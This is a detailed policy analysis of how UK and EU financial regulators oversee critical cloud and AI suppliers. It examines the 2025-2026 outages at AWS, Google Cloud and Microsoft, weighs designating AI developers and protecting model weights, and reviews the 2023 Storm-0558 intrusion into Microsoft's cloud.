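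However, binding directions are more useful than recommendations for dealing with split incentives. A direction can also specify a result and leave the provider's engineers to choose the method. The UK would improve its regime by adding a moderate fine for withholding information, and the EU would improve its own by making some of its recommendations binding.

So far, these differences exist only in the written rules. As of early December 2026, the British regulators do not appear to have published any directions or sanctions against a CTP. The Bank of England and the other regulators have said they will use the first year after a designation mainly to understand the company and the risks it poses.

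### The agreement between the UK and the EU

The UK regulators and the ESAs signed a cooperation agreement on 14 January 2026, six months before the UK designated any critical third parties. Muvija M and Young (2026) reported in *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* that, according to a person familiar with the Bank of England's thinking, the agreement could still take effect.

The strongest commitments in the European Supervisory Authorities and UK Financial Authorities' *Memorandum of Understanding on cooperation, exchange of information and coordination of oversight* cover providers that both sides have designated. The authorities promise to use their best endeavours to share important information about these providers and to help each other with uncooperative ones headquartered in the EU or the UK. These commitments clearly cover AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Bloomberg.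 Oracle's coverage is less certain because each side designated a different Oracle company, though the authorities could choose to treat them as one.

The British regulators and the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) must tell each other about serious disputes with a provider they both oversee. The British regulators report when they appoint investigators and whether they decide to impose sanctions. The ESAs report when a provider rejects a recommendation, receives a penalty or is publicly named for non-compliance.

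This could let each regime make up for a weakness in the other. Suppose EU examiners found a flaw in Microsoft's cloud and Microsoft refused to fix it. The ESAs would tell the British regulators, who could investigate the flaw themselves and order a fix if it threatened the UK financial system. If Microsoft used the same software across Europe, EU banks would benefit too. The ESAs could in turn use their fines to obtain a document and share it with the British regulators, as far as the law allowed.

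The memorandum is not legally binding, and either side can decline a request that would break its own laws, be too burdensome or conflict with the public interest.

The procedures for inspections also differ. When the ESAs want to inspect a site in the UK, DORA's conditions for inspections outside the EU apply, including the provider's consent. If the provider is also a CTP and the UK regulators do not reply within 15 business days, the ESAs may assume that the regulators do not object. When the UK regulators want to inspect a site in the EU, they must tell the ESAs whether the provider has consented, but the memorandum does not make consent a condition.

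The two sides also plan to warn each other about major disruption at a provider, exchange incident reports and try to coordinate their responses. They may also jointly observe CTPs' incident exercises. The first four CTPs must hold theirs by July 2027.

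## Cloud outages of 2025 and 2026 as tests of direct oversight

AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft each had a major outage between October 2025 and November 2026. The AWS outage came a month before the ESAs published their first list of critical providers. The EU and the UK had both designated Google Cloud and Microsoft by the time of their outages.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
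| Date | 20 October 2025 | 20 October 2026 | 12–13 November 2026 |
| Length of main impact | 14 hours 32 minutes | 6 hours 8 minutes | 23 hours 50 minutes |
| What failed | A database's internet addresses | Power to a London data centre | Servers that connect users to email |
| Time since EU designation | Not yet designated | 11 months | Almost 12 months |
| Time since UK designation | Not yet designated | 3 months | 4 months |

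### AWS, October 2025

The outage began in AWS's northern Virginia region, a group of data centres, at 07:48 British time. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), it started in DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Software finds DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book, and AWS updates the addresses automatically. One program writes plans that list the available servers, and three copies of another apply them.

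That morning one copy was running unusually slowly and overwrote a new plan with a much older one. Another copy, which was clearing out old plans, then deleted the older plan. This left DynamoDB with no addresses in the region, and engineers had to repair the record by hand.

They did so in 2 hours 37 minutes, but the outage lasted almost 12 hours longer. While DynamoDB was down, the system that manages AWS's physical servers lost contact with many of them. It then tried to re-register so many at once that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, but a backlog of network settings then caused further failures.

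AWS's summary names no customers. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) cites an October 2025 cloud outage that affected many financial firms but does not name the provider. The description fits AWS, but Microsoft's Azure also failed that month. Microsoft's *MO1181369* (2025) attributes a disruption of about eight hours on 29 and 30 October to a faulty configuration change.

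Neither regime gave regulators direct authority over AWS on the day of the outage, because the ESAs and the Treasury had not yet designated any providers. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

Direct oversight would probably not have found the original flaw, since AWS's engineers had missed it and it appeared only when two programs acted in an unlucky order. Rules on change control would not have helped much either, because AWS attributes the outage to a hidden defect and does not blame a recent change.

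Overseers could have done more about the architecture. For over an hour, some customers in every AWS region could not query Redshift, a data analysis service, because the service looked up their user groups in Virginia. A bank using Redshift in Frankfurt could hardly have known this. The UK now requires CTPs to map such dependencies, and its regulators could order a CTP to remove a dependency.

They could also have asked how customers would get help during an outage. AWS moved its support centre to another region as planned, but a faulty account system stopped customers from opening support cases for almost three hours. An incident exercise with customers might have exposed the fault.

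AWS promised to fix the flaw before turning the address automation back on, and to test how its server management system recovers. According to its page of post-event summaries, AWS has a standing commitment to publish a summary after any major event and keep it available for at least five years. Similar reports by designated providers are therefore weak evidence that oversight has made them more open.

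### Google Cloud, October 2026

Google's London region has three zones, which are supposed to fail separately. According to Google Cloud (2026), an underground cable fault cut the mains supply to a data centre in one zone at 06:53 on 20 October. The site normally has two mains feeds, but staff had already disconnected one for repairs after a generator test six days earlier revealed problems.

Batteries carried the load for a few minutes, but the generators did not start. The control system measured voltage on the outer side of the open switch, where the disconnected feed was still live, so it registered a healthy supply. Google's backup controller ran the same logic. The false reading also blocked staff from transferring the load remotely.

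The data halls had power again by 08:20, but the sudden power loss had damaged the state of many storage devices, and Google held services back while the devices recovered. Google counts the main impact as ending at 13:08. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* says the outage lasted about eight hours, which would put its end close to when Google posted its closing notice.

Some customers were affected even though they had spread their systems across all three zones, which should have protected them. Work displaced from the failed zone overloaded the other two, and some services for the whole region depended on components in the failed zone. Apigee X, which manages connections between programs, was meant to keep one copy of its data in each zone. A scheduling error had put two of the three copies in the zone that lost power, and Apigee X returned errors for more than seven hours.

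Revolut's customers could not pay by card, withdraw cash or make transfers for several hours, according to ITPro. A source told Reuters that Google caused this, according to The News International's *Google confirms cloud outage ‘mitigated’ after ‘power event’ disrupts banks, courts* (2026). Some customers of HSBC and Lloyds Banking Group could not log in. The Indian Express' *Google Cloud outage triggers service disruptions across UK banks and websites* (2026) cautioned that nobody had confirmed that Google caused every disruption that day, although the budgeting app Emma blamed its failure on Google. ING in Germany also reported login problems, but Enikos.gr's *«Έπεσε» το Google Cloud* treated these as a separate announcement, and no trouble had been reported at Google's Frankfurt site.

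The FCA and the PRA asked Google for more information, and ITPro linked the request to Google's status as a critical third party. Google's duties on change management and incident reporting already applied. Its interim self-assessment had been due a week earlier, but its incident plan and first exercise with customers were months away.

Change control could have helped here because the repair was planned. Before disconnecting one feed, Google could have tested whether the generators would start if the other feed failed. But Google was already testing its generators every quarter, so a general duty to test might have changed nothing. An overseer would have had to ask specifically about backup power during maintenance.

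Overseers could also have asked Google to check where it kept copies of important data, which would have cost little. Spare capacity in the other zones costs more and would mainly benefit banks and their customers, so Google might not keep enough to absorb the loss of a zone unless British regulators directed it to.

No regulator could have prevented the cable fault, and Google expects customers who rent virtual servers in a single zone to arrange their own backup elsewhere. It is unclear how Revolut had arranged its systems, and therefore whether Google or Revolut could have avoided the failed payments more cheaply. Scott Dawson, who runs the payments company DECTA UK, asked in ITPro how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one.

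Customers may also have needed an earlier warning. Google's engineers received alerts four minutes after the power loss, but its public incident log entry dates from 09:35, more than two and a half hours after the loss. Google may have told customers sooner by other means. It has promised a system that automatically turns alerts into notices, while the British rules require only that a first report be made as soon as practicable.

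Google published a detailed report on 27 October and revised it in early November. It listed repairs with dates, including checks of similar control systems worldwide by 15 November. Between the two versions, the expected date for repairing the cable moved from 30 October to 13 November. Readers can see that delay, but they have to trust Google when it says it has finished a task, whereas overseers can ask for proof.

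### Microsoft, November 2026

From 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day, many Microsoft 365 customers could not open their email. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* describes a flaw in the gateway servers that pass users' requests to Microsoft's services. The flaw came from a fix that Microsoft began installing in July. The fix ran worldwide for over three months without visible trouble, but it could exhaust a server's resources under certain workloads.

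About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft's systems moved traffic from Teams, its meeting and messaging service, onto the gateway that also served email. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service. When American traffic peaked, servers began to fail. Their work moved to the remaining servers, which then failed too. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. A separate fault disabled the barriers that should have contained the problem.

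Microsoft's normal tools could not quickly reverse a change made months earlier. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the fix, restart it again and put it back into service, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Waiting traffic overwhelmed some servers as soon as they came back.

The outage delayed work at trading firms, some of which had to confirm trades by fax, according to *Microsoft restores service to Outlook and Teams after global outage* (2026). Some companies could not publish their results on time. Teams meetings mostly continued, and Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages.

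The losses roughly show how the costs of an outage are divided. A Michigan research institute put the economic damage at almost $7 billion, while Microsoft might have to refund up to about $800 million a day, according to Realitatea Financiară's *Microsoft își cere scuze pentru pana globală* (2026). The refund figure is probably too high, since it implies subscriptions worth nearly $300 billion a year. Even so, it is only about a ninth of the estimated damage. Insurers would cover little of the rest, since an analyst at Morningstar DBRS expected insured losses of $300 million to $500 million.

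Both regimes covered Microsoft, but the British rules on change management apply only to systemic services. The authorities do not appear to have said publicly whether Microsoft's email service is one. The British government said it was working with Microsoft on the outage. Financial regulators may also have questioned the company privately, since they do not have to publish their questions.

If the rules did cover email, Microsoft could argue that it had followed them, because it had tested the July fix and installed it gradually. But ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that the tests used different traffic from the real service and mostly older machines with fewer processor cores, while the flaw was worse on newer machines. An overseer with enough technical staff might have noticed the mismatch, but would have been less likely to find the faulty code. The British regulators were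 also only just starting work when Microsoft began to install that code.

Overseers could have influenced the architecture more. Microsoft now plans to make its failure zones smaller, divide gateway capacity and change how it handles Teams traffic after a failure, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). The ESAs could recommend such changes before an outage, and the British regulators could set a deadline for them if the service is systemic. Microsoft gave customers its preliminary report on 16 November and has since released a full one.

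### Slow restarts

Much of the damage in all three cases came after engineers had corrected the original fault or begun to.

| Outage | Time until the first effective repair | Further time until the main impact ended |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 2 hours 37 minutes, when addresses were back | 11 hours 55 minutes |
| Google Cloud | 1 hour 20 minutes, when data halls had power | 4 hours 48 minutes |
| Microsoft | 15 hours, when part of the gateway had the repair | 8 hours 50 minutes |

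Direct oversight could probably help most by requiring providers to practise restarting after a complete failure, with a realistic backlog of work waiting. A regulator would not have to predict the next flaw to require this, because the test would be useful whether a cable, an address system or a software update had caused the failure.

Providers could fairly object that a full restart of a live system could itself cause an outage. They could test a separate copy instead, but a copy may behave differently from the live system, as Microsoft's test machines did. The overseers and the provider would have to agree on a test large enough to reveal problems without putting customers at much risk.

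### Whether either regime has improved resilience

It is too early to tell much from these outages about what mature oversight could do. The British regulators are still in their introductory first year, and are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of oversight, as Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reported. The ESAs were still in their first full cycle of examinations when Google's and Microsoft's clouds failed.

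Nor does the lack of public findings show that the regimes are working quietly, since nobody can observe the outages that oversight prevented.

Counting outages would not settle the question soon. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider averages two serious outages a year and oversight cuts this to one. If outages happen independently, the number in any given year will still vary a lot by chance.

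| Period observed | Average number without improvement | Average number if oversight halves it | Result taken as improvement | Chance of that result with no improvement | Chance of missing a real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider for one year | 2 | 1 | 1 or fewer | 41% | 26% |
| One provider for five years | 10 | 5 | 7 or fewer | 22% | 13% |
| Three providers for five years | 30 | 15 | 21 or fewer | 5% | 5% |

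Even five years of data from three providers would not prove that oversight caused a fall in outages, since providers also improve for commercial reasons. Comparing Europe with other regions would help only a little, because providers run much of the same software everywhere, and a repair ordered in London may also protect customers in Tokyo.

Recovery times would be more informative if regulators compared similar failures. Google's London cooling failure in July 2022 took 35 hours 15 minutes to resolve fully (Google Cloud, 2022), and a power failure in Frankfurt in October 2024 lasted 7 hours 39 minutes (Google Cloud, 2024). The 6 hours 8 minutes in London in 2026 is weak evidence of faster recovery, because Google counted only the main impact and because a voltage drop in the Netherlands three months earlier had disrupted some services for 14 hours 55 minutes (Google Cloud, 2026). A fair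 comparison would use the same definition of recovery each time and check each recovery time against the maximum disruption the provider had set for the service.

Tracking repeated causes would show whether providers learn from failures, but the result depends on how broadly regulators define a cause. DynamoDB also failed in AWS's eastern US region in September 2015 and affected services that depended on it, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*. Regulators could treat the two failures as a repeat because the same dependency spread the damage, or as separate problems if the technical faults differed. A more useful test would be whether a weakness caused harm again after the date the provider had promised to remove it by.

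From March 2027, the new British reporting rules will also cover serious incidents at financial firms, but not near misses, according to Mondaq's *Operational Resilience* (2026). If Google's generators started correctly during the next cable fault and no customer noticed, the event would not appear in those reports. Regulators would have to get that information from the CTPs.

The British regulators have promised to evaluate their approach, according to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026). They and the ESAs could begin by publishing how many repairs they asked for each year, how many of those the providers finished on time and how many the overseers tested themselves. These totals would not have to identify a provider or describe a flaw that an attacker could use.

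## AI companies as critical suppliers to finance

The EU and the UK have not designated any company that is mainly an AI developer. Google and Microsoft build AI models as well as running clouds, but Anthropic and OpenAI are on neither list. During 2026, British MPs and EU officials increasingly expected this to change.

### The Treasury Committee's recommendation

In June 2025 Professor Sandra Wachter told MPs that large banks were investing heavily in AI but still bought it mainly from outside vendors such as OpenAI, Google and Meta (UK Parliament transcript). That September Meg Hillier, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, wrote to AWS, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Hillier 2025, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*). She reminded them that the Treasury could designate AI providers as critical third parties, and asked how this would affect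 them. She also asked about outages and, in most of the letters, about biased outputs and market volatility, but not about theft of the models.

Radmore reports in *AI providers respond to Treasury Committee* that the largest providers expected the Treasury to designate them and supported the regime, but warned against duplicating existing oversight. Some smaller companies, and some that did not focus on finance, did not expect to be designated. Meta said it had no specific strategy for financial services, while Anthropic pointed to a version of its Claude model built for financial institutions.

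The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, said the Treasury must designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The MPs could not see why the Treasury had been so slow to use its powers. They wanted the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee to monitor progress and, if necessary, make a formal recommendation to the Treasury. They also called on the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests of AI-driven market shocks.

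The Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions during 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. She agreed that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability. But she said the evidence suggested that financial firms' use of advanced AI did not yet create systemic risk, though the risk could grow quickly.

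The committee softened its position in July. According to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*, it welcomed the first designations, although they included no specialist AI developer, and said only that the government might need to consider specific AI firms as their use in finance grew.

### The alarm over Mythos

In April 2026 financial authorities began to worry about AI for a different reason, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company said could find and exploit weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers if a user told it to. Retail Banker International reported that Anthropic at first gave access only to a small group of large technology and financial firms, so that they could secure important systems before similar tools became widely available.

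On 7 April the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting in Washington. They wanted to make sure banks knew about the risk and were taking precautions, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). British authorities prepared similar warnings for major banks, insurers and exchanges. In June, a letter to Bessent published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cited a prediction that other organisations would release comparable models within 18 months, and noted that financial institutions had become more reliant on outside vendors.

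The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, issued a formal warning about systemic cyber risks from frontier AI models on 25 June and published it on 7 July. The board urged financial institutions to strengthen their defences and encouraged authorities to consider these risks in their oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ESRB issues warning on systemic cyber risks from frontier AI models* (2026).

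These warnings were mostly about attackers using AI against banks, whereas designation is designed for the danger of a bank losing a model it relies on. Criminals could use Mythos to break into a bank even if the bank had never bought anything from Anthropic. The two dangers could overlap, however, if banks came to rely on such models to find flaws in their own software before attackers did. Losing access for a week would then leave them less protected against attackers who had a similar tool.

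### The ESAs' statement and the December remarks

The EU's supervisors set out what they wanted from banks in the European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), published on 31 July. They encouraged financial entities to improve their defences in three areas:

- prevention, for example by keeping an up-to-date inventory of systems, including AI components, and installing security patches faster;
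- detection, for example by scanning for weaknesses continuously instead of at set intervals;
- management of an attack, for example by testing how the firm would cope if several systems failed at once, and keeping backups that the same attack could not reach.

The list of suggested actions adds no legal requirements. The law firm Goodwin pointed out in *Frontier AI and DORA* that the statement also places no new legal duties on AI developers. Goodwin expected banks to pass the pressure on by asking developers more detailed questions about how they govern their models, report incidents and depend on cloud companies. Financial authorities therefore still deal with AI developers through the developers' customers, as they once did with cloud companies, and a small bank is unlikely to get better answers from OpenAI than it got from Amazon.

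The statement affects the 19 providers already under EU oversight more directly. The ESAs had asked relevant providers how they were managing the new risks and used the answers in planning their work for 2027. The ESAs expect next year's examinations to cover how well prepared providers are for attacks that use AI.

On 2 December Marc Andries, who directs the ESAs' joint oversight work, told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining the regime and would probably meet the criteria in future, but he gave no timetable. Francesco Mazzaferro, who heads the secretariat of the European Systemic Risk Board, said AI companies would become eligible as financial institutions used AI more widely. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI firm to be on the list "sooner rather than later".

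None of the three said that any AI company already qualified. The companies' interest in designation doesn't change this, since DORA applies the same criteria to volunteers as to everyone else. Their interest does suggest that they would not fight designation very hard. An AI company might prefer answering questions from one team of examiners to answering them from hundreds of banks.

### Applying the tests to an AI developer

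A Bank of England and FCA survey found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms (reported in Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The figure does not show how much these firms depend on any one developer, because third-party AI can mean a small fraud-scoring tool from a specialist vendor as well as a frontier model, and several developers share the market.

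The share also does not show what would happen if a model stopped working. AWS told the Treasury Committee that it saw AI used most for chatbots, document processing, taking on new customers, loan assessments, risk management and market analysis, according to Radmore. A bank that loses its loan-assessment model for a day can usually leave applications until the next morning, but a bank that has replaced most of its fraud team with AI agents might have to stop payments if those agents failed. The Financial Policy Committee has asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets, where it would be harder to wait for a failed system to be restored.

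We can apply DORA's first-step test to an invented developer, Halden. In this example, 3,000 of the EU's 5,000 banks use Halden's models. Most use them to draft documents or write software, and only 700 use them for a critical or important function, such as screening payments for fraud. We assume that these 700 are large enough for Halden to pass the test on assets, and that Halden also has enough systemically important customers.

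| Group of banks | Number | Share of all banks | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use Halden for anything | 3,000 | 60% | None |
| Use Halden for a critical or important function | 700 | 14% | Passes the 10% size test |
| Do so under a contract with Halden itself | 300 | 6% | Would fail if only these banks counted |
| Use it for such a function and would find switching very difficult | 350 | 7% | Below 10% |
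| Use it for such a function and have no alternative, because rivals lack capacity | 560 | 11.2% | Above 10%, which is enough |

Halden passes the size test only if the ESAs count the 400 banks that get its models through another company, usually a cloud provider. DORA allows the ESAs to count indirect customers, but a bank might list the cloud provider in its register and omit the model.

The last two rows concern how easily banks could replace Halden. Software that sends questions to one model can often send them to another, and most of a bank's records stay where they are, so switching is easier than moving a large database between clouds. The bank still has to check that the new model makes acceptable decisions, because instructions that worked well with Halden's model may work badly with a rival's. In this example, half of the 700 banks would find switching very difficult, too few to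 meet the threshold.

Halden passes the test because rival developers have spare computing capacity for only 140 of the 700 banks. If rivals added capacity for another 100, the share without an alternative would fall to 9.2% and Halden would fail. A developer could therefore start or stop meeting the criteria as the supply of AI chips changed, even if banks used its models in the same way.

A second model may also be a poor backup. If both developers run their models on the same cloud, an outage there could stop both. A government can also interrupt access. In June 2026 the US government temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a review by other agencies, according to S&P Global (2026). The Commerce Department used its powers over technology that might reach a foreign military or spy agency, according to a news report published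 by Rep. Liccardo's office. In July a committee of MPs warned about Britain's reliance on American models, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. A European bank that kept a second American model in reserve could lose both if Washington restricted them together. Designating a developer would not remove this risk, because a British or EU regulator cannot order the American government to restore access.

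The British test has no percentages, so Halden's designation in the UK would depend on whether the Treasury thought a failure could threaten the financial system. Breeden's account of the evidence in April would have given an AI developer a good argument that it did not meet the test. The November survey weakens that argument but does not by itself defeat it.

### Buying a model directly or through a cloud

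A bank can buy access to an AI model directly from its developer or through a large cloud provider. For example, Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its Bedrock service. If the bank buys through a designated cloud provider, the authorities can already oversee part of what it buys.

| Part of the service | Bought from the developer | Bought through a designated cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and servers | Possibly, if the developer uses a designated cloud | Yes |
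| Customer accounts, access controls and the connection to the model | No | Yes, where the cloud provider runs them |
| Training, updates and withdrawal of the model | No | Only indirectly, through the cloud provider |

The table shows what the authorities can oversee, but they may choose to oversee less. In the UK, detailed rules on resilience apply only to services that the authorities have identified as systemic, and the authorities do not appear to have said whether those include any cloud provider's AI service.

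The gap in oversight is larger when a bank buys access to a model directly from its developer, even if the model runs in the same Amazon data centre. Amazon's customer is then the developer. The ESAs can consider services that reach banks through subcontractors, but the British regulators might have difficulty treating Amazon's contract with an AI company as a systemic service to finance. Nobody directly oversees the developer's own systems for logging customers in and handling their requests.

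Oversight of the cloud also misses problems that arise from the model. Suppose a bank screens a million payments a day with Halden's model, which normally flags 2,000 for staff to check. Halden releases an update, and the model starts to flag 8,000. The cloud provider has no outage to report, but the bank's staff cannot check them all and customers wait days for their money.

The bank could reduce this risk by testing each update before using it, if Halden lets customers stay on the old version long enough. British regulators could require the cloud provider to manage the risk from Halden as one of its suppliers. But Halden itself would be subject to the rules on testing and approving changes only if it were designated. Google is a partial exception, because the same corporate group develops the Gemini models and sells them through Google Cloud, so British regulators can ask it about both.

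Financial firms and suppliers have begun to divide these tasks more clearly. Breeden described a shared responsibility model published by an industry taskforce that the Bank supports. The model sets a baseline for how AI providers and financial firms manage security risks between them. It may help a bank see which checks it has to make itself, but it gives regulators no power over the developer.

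### Whether designation would protect model weights

Designation would let financial authorities examine whether an AI developer can keep its service running, recover from an outage and protect banks' data. Protecting the model weights mostly falls outside the purpose of designation. Breeden described the British regime's objective as managing the risks from "a failure in, or disruption to," a CTP's services to financial firms. A thief can copy the weights without disrupting those services, because the developer keeps its own copy and banks can go on using the model without noticing the theft.

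The British rules on incident reports might not cover the theft of model weights either, because they concern harm to services and to customers' assets, and the weights belong to the developer. A designated developer would probably still have to tell the regulators about a theft under its general duty to be open with them, but only after it had happened.

A developer has to keep a copy of its model's weights on the machines that answer banks' requests, so better security for the banking service would also give the weights some protection. However, the developer may have other copies on machines that its researchers use, which an attacker could target instead, and it may be training a more powerful model that no bank can buy yet. British oversight covers only systemic services, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*,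 so it would not normally extend to those copies or the new model.

The alarm over Mythos offers an argument for a broader reading. If criminals stole a model that was very good at finding flaws, they could use it against many banks at once. British regulators might try to use their broad power of direction to order a developer to protect its weights better. The developer would reply that Parliament created the regime to deal with service failures, and that the broader reading would let financial regulators control anything dangerous a supplier owned. The developer's argument seems stronger, though the wording of the power leaves some doubt.

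The EU's Lead Overseer could more easily raise the subject, because it only makes recommendations. But research copies seem to fall largely outside its remit, and the developer could refuse to follow the recommendations. The ESAs' July statement doesn't mention model weights. The closest it comes is advising banks to keep their own source code secret, since an AI model could search it for flaws. On the security of the models themselves, the ESAs refer to the EU's AI Act, which places extra cybersecurity duties on providers of the most capable models.

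### Designating now or waiting

The main reason to designate AI developers soon is that oversight takes a long time to start working. In the UK, designation and the first year's tasks take about 18 months. Regulators who waited until banks depended on a developer would have little idea during those months how well it could recover from a failure.

However, the law does not let authorities designate a company only because it may become important. A developer designated too early could challenge the decision, although the largest ones seem willing to cooperate. The overseers are also still learning how the hyperscalers work, and specialists who moved to examine an AI company would have less time for the clouds it probably runs on. Rachel Blake, the minister responsible, told the Treasury Committee that the British government wants to keep its list of critical third parties short (Beyond the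 Vote, *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime*, 2026).

The AI market could also change so quickly that regulators pick the wrong companies to oversee. This objection is weaker, because the EU regularly reviews its list and can remove providers, according to PwC Legal's *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA*. Examining a company unnecessarily would waste some money and staff time, but it would not commit the authorities to overseeing that company permanently.

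The choice depends largely on how fast banks' dependence grows. Suppose, with invented figures, that overseeing one AI developer costs £5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious outage by one percentage point. The oversight is worth its cost once an outage would cause £500 million of harm. If an outage today would cause £100 million of harm and the authorities need 18 months to prepare, the right time to start preparing is 18 months before the harm is expected to reach £500 million.

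| Growth in the harm from an outage | Harm reaches £500 million in | Authorities should start |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 2 years 4 months | In 10 months |
| Triples every year | 1 year 6 months | Now |
| Quadruples every year | 1 year 2 months | 4 months ago |

The Treasury Committee's original deadline makes sense if banks are quickly giving AI agents control of payments, but waiting is reasonable if they are mostly adding chatbots.

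The best course for now is to gather evidence, talk to the likely candidates, and designate them only once the evidence shows that important services depend on them. That requires more frequent data, because the Bank and the FCA survey the sector's use of AI only every two years. If dependence tripled each year, it would grow ninefold between surveys. The new British registers of supplier contracts, due from March 2027, could help provide this data if banks had to name the AI model behind each important service as well as the company that sold it to them.

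## The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's cloud, and what it implies for model weights

Capital One could have prevented its breach by configuring its own firewall correctly. The victims of a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's hosted email had no comparable option, because the attackers got in through a layer that only Microsoft controlled. AI developers that keep their model weights in another company's cloud also depend on a layer that only the provider controls.

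### What happened in 2023

The attackers belonged to a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators believe works for the Chinese government. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals around the world. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the American ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The attackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

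When someone signs in to cloud email, the provider issues a digital pass, called a token, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can forge tokens. Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. It should not have worked for government or company email, but it did because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks.

Microsoft had planned to retire this 2016 key in March 2021. But it was still replacing its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped doing so in 2021 after the work led to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys, so the key still worked in 2023.

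That decision made an outage less likely and a successful theft more likely. Customers notice an outage within minutes and complain to Microsoft, but they could not see that a key was out of date. A regulator that judged Microsoft only by how often its services failed might have approved of the decision.

The State Department detected the intrusion on 15 June 2023, before Microsoft did. It used a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence, so a customer on a cheaper one could not have run the same check. The department could only report the intrusion, because Microsoft had to cancel the key, which it did on 24 June.

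Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the attackers had obtained the key and could not confirm any of them. In September 2023 it published what it called the most probable explanation, then realised it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation. It told the board this in November but did not correct the public statement until March 2024. Customers therefore spent about six months judging their own risk from an account that Microsoft, for most of that time, knew was wrong.

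### What the board concluded about Microsoft's investment

The board, a US government body with members from the public and private sectors, found that the intrusion was preventable. It described a corporate culture that "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". The board based this finding on the decisions it examined, so we can't infer from it how much more Microsoft should have spent.

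The Cyber Safety Review Board's report is most persuasive when it compares Microsoft with other cloud providers. Investigators link Storm-0558 to a 2009 hacking campaign against Google and more than 20 other companies. Google later rebuilt its identity system so that it could check most passes against a record of those it had issued, and it automated the replacement of keys where possible. AWS gave each customer separate keys and tied each signature to a specific request. The Board listed eight such protections and found that each was already in use at one or more major providers.

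Microsoft can't easily argue that the protections were impractical or too expensive, since some of its competitors had put them in place years earlier. Their earlier work is also evidence against the idea that all hosts neglect security, though Google had a particular reason to act because it had been a victim itself.

In January 2024, before the board had finished its review, Microsoft disclosed another intrusion, which the US government attributes to Russian intelligence. Those attackers read senior staff's email and later reached some of Microsoft's source code. The board took this as a sign that Microsoft had not yet fixed its security problems. It recommended that the chief executive publish a security plan with deadlines and consider delaying new features until security had improved substantially.

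### What Microsoft has changed

Microsoft fixed the flaw in its checks and replaced its other signing keys by early July 2023. In November it announced a wider programme, the Secure Future Initiative. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts the work so far at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. That is about 31,000 years of work, which would cost roughly $6 billion at $200,000 per engineer per year.

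Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), a progress report from July, states that phishing-resistant sign-in methods now cover 99.97% of the company's user and device pairs. Microsoft has also shut down 1.4 million unused applications and removed public access to more than 732,000 resources. Each month it patches about 3 million vulnerabilities in containers, which are packages of software that run in the cloud. According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three of the programme's objectives have reached their target, three are close and twelve have made significant progress. The company has also added hardware to Azure that protects cryptographic keys, which is relevant to the 2023 weakness.

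Robert Joyce, who served on the board, wrote that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve its basic security (Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*). His view carries some weight because he had also endorsed the criticism.

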